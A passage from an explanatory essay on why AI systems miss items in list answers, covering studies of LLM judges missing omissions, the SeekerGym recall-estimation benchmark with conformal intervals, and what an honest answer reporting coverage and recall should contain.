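Omissions are also hard for models to detect when the complete source is worded differently from the text being checked. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this with transcripts of medical consultations and the notes that AI systems write from them. They removed, added or altered a fact in correct notes, then had a judge model score the original and edited versions separately against the transcript. Across eight judge setups, the edited version scored lower in 79 to 94%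 of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

Fox and colleagues argue that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. The best of their eight original setups that gave scores caught 8% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 7% of the complete ones. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note caught 25% and wrongly flagged 3%. A single prompt that told the model to do both steps caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%.

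The remedy is to look for omissions by checking a series of named facts, which models do well. For a closed set, the official register can supply the names. For an open set, the system would have to write the checklist itself, and it would probably leave out the same obscure lighthouses it left off the list. Search agents have a similar problem because they judge documents well but fail to find many relevant ones.

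### Estimating the share found

A system that can't name the missing members might still estimate how many there are. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine learning research. An agent received a document's summary and searched for the document's other passages. The researchers knew how many passages there were, so they could calculate the share that each agent found.

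The best agents found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of those in the surveys. Marking where the missing passages belonged in a Wikipedia article again helped, raising the share Qwen3 235B found from 41.0% to 57.6%, but a real search has no such markers.

In a separate test, Kim and colleagues gave six models a random selection of passages from a document and asked what share of the whole it was. Four of the models' estimates were less accurate than always answering with the average share. All six models overestimated the share when given very few passages, as happens early in a search. Gemini 2.0 Flash often judged a tiny selection to be almost complete. GPT-OSS 120B gave the best estimates. The current leading models are much more capable than these six and may do better.

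Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to turn each estimate into an interval. The method needs only a set of cases with known answers:

1. Ask the model for its estimate in each case. The Wikipedia test used 297 cases.
2. Record how far each estimate is from the true share.
3. Sort these errors and find the one that about 90% of them do not exceed. With 297 cases, this is the 269th smallest.
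4. For a new case, add this error to the model's estimate and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

The interval contains the true share at least 90% of the time, however poor the model's estimates are. Poor estimates make the interval wider. On Wikipedia, it extended 38 percentage points on either side of the estimate for GPT-OSS 120B and 74 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Suppose GPT-OSS had found 18 lighthouses and estimated that these were 70% of the county's total. The interval would run from 32% to 100%, so the county could have from 18 to 56. For Gemini, any estimate between 26% and 74% would give an interval from 0 to 100%.

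Kim and colleagues propose that an agent stop when the lower end of its interval reaches a recall target set by the user. With a margin of 38 points, the lower end cannot exceed 62%, even if the model estimates that it has found everything. A user who asked for 90% recall would never get a signal to stop.

The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, as if someone had shuffled them and picked one at random. Kim and colleagues met this condition by choosing passages at random. Real agents find the easy passages first and then stall, so the 90% guarantee may not hold for them. The guarantee might also fail if someone set the margin using well-documented closed sets, such as the constellations, and applied it to obscure lighthouses.

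Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all cases, so the intervals could be right 99% of the time for well-covered topics and much less often for obscure ones.

### What an honest answer would contain

An honest answer to a list question would give the reader four things besides the names:

- **Sources covered:** for example, the government light list, a lighthouse directory and 60 web pages.
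- **Sources not covered:** for example, local archives, pages in other languages and a file that would not open.
- **A range for recall:** for example, "Two searches found 25 lighthouses, and their overlap suggests that at least 30 exist, so this list is at most about 83% complete."
- **Confidence in each entry:** for example, a mark that separates lighthouses in an official record from those that only one web page mentions.

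The two lists of sources are the easiest to get right, because software can compile much of them from a log of searches and opened pages, without relying on the model's judgement of its own knowledge. The range for recall is harder, because overlap between searches gives only an upper limit, and an interval based on the model's own estimate may be too wide to be useful. For individual entries, the type of source is probably a better guide than the model's stated confidence, because post-trained models are often confidently wrong.

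No published test appears to require all of this from models. *SeekerGym* scores only the estimate of the share found. The study of agents searching closed collections didn't instruct them to warn of missing answers but recorded whether they did, and two of the three rarely did. Developers have little reason to train models to add the rest when tests grade only the names.

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers would act on such a report, either. A range for recall might make them cautious, but it doesn't show them where to look, whereas a list of unsearched sources does. An experiment could give some people the bare list and others the full report, then compare how many of the missing lighthouses each group finds.
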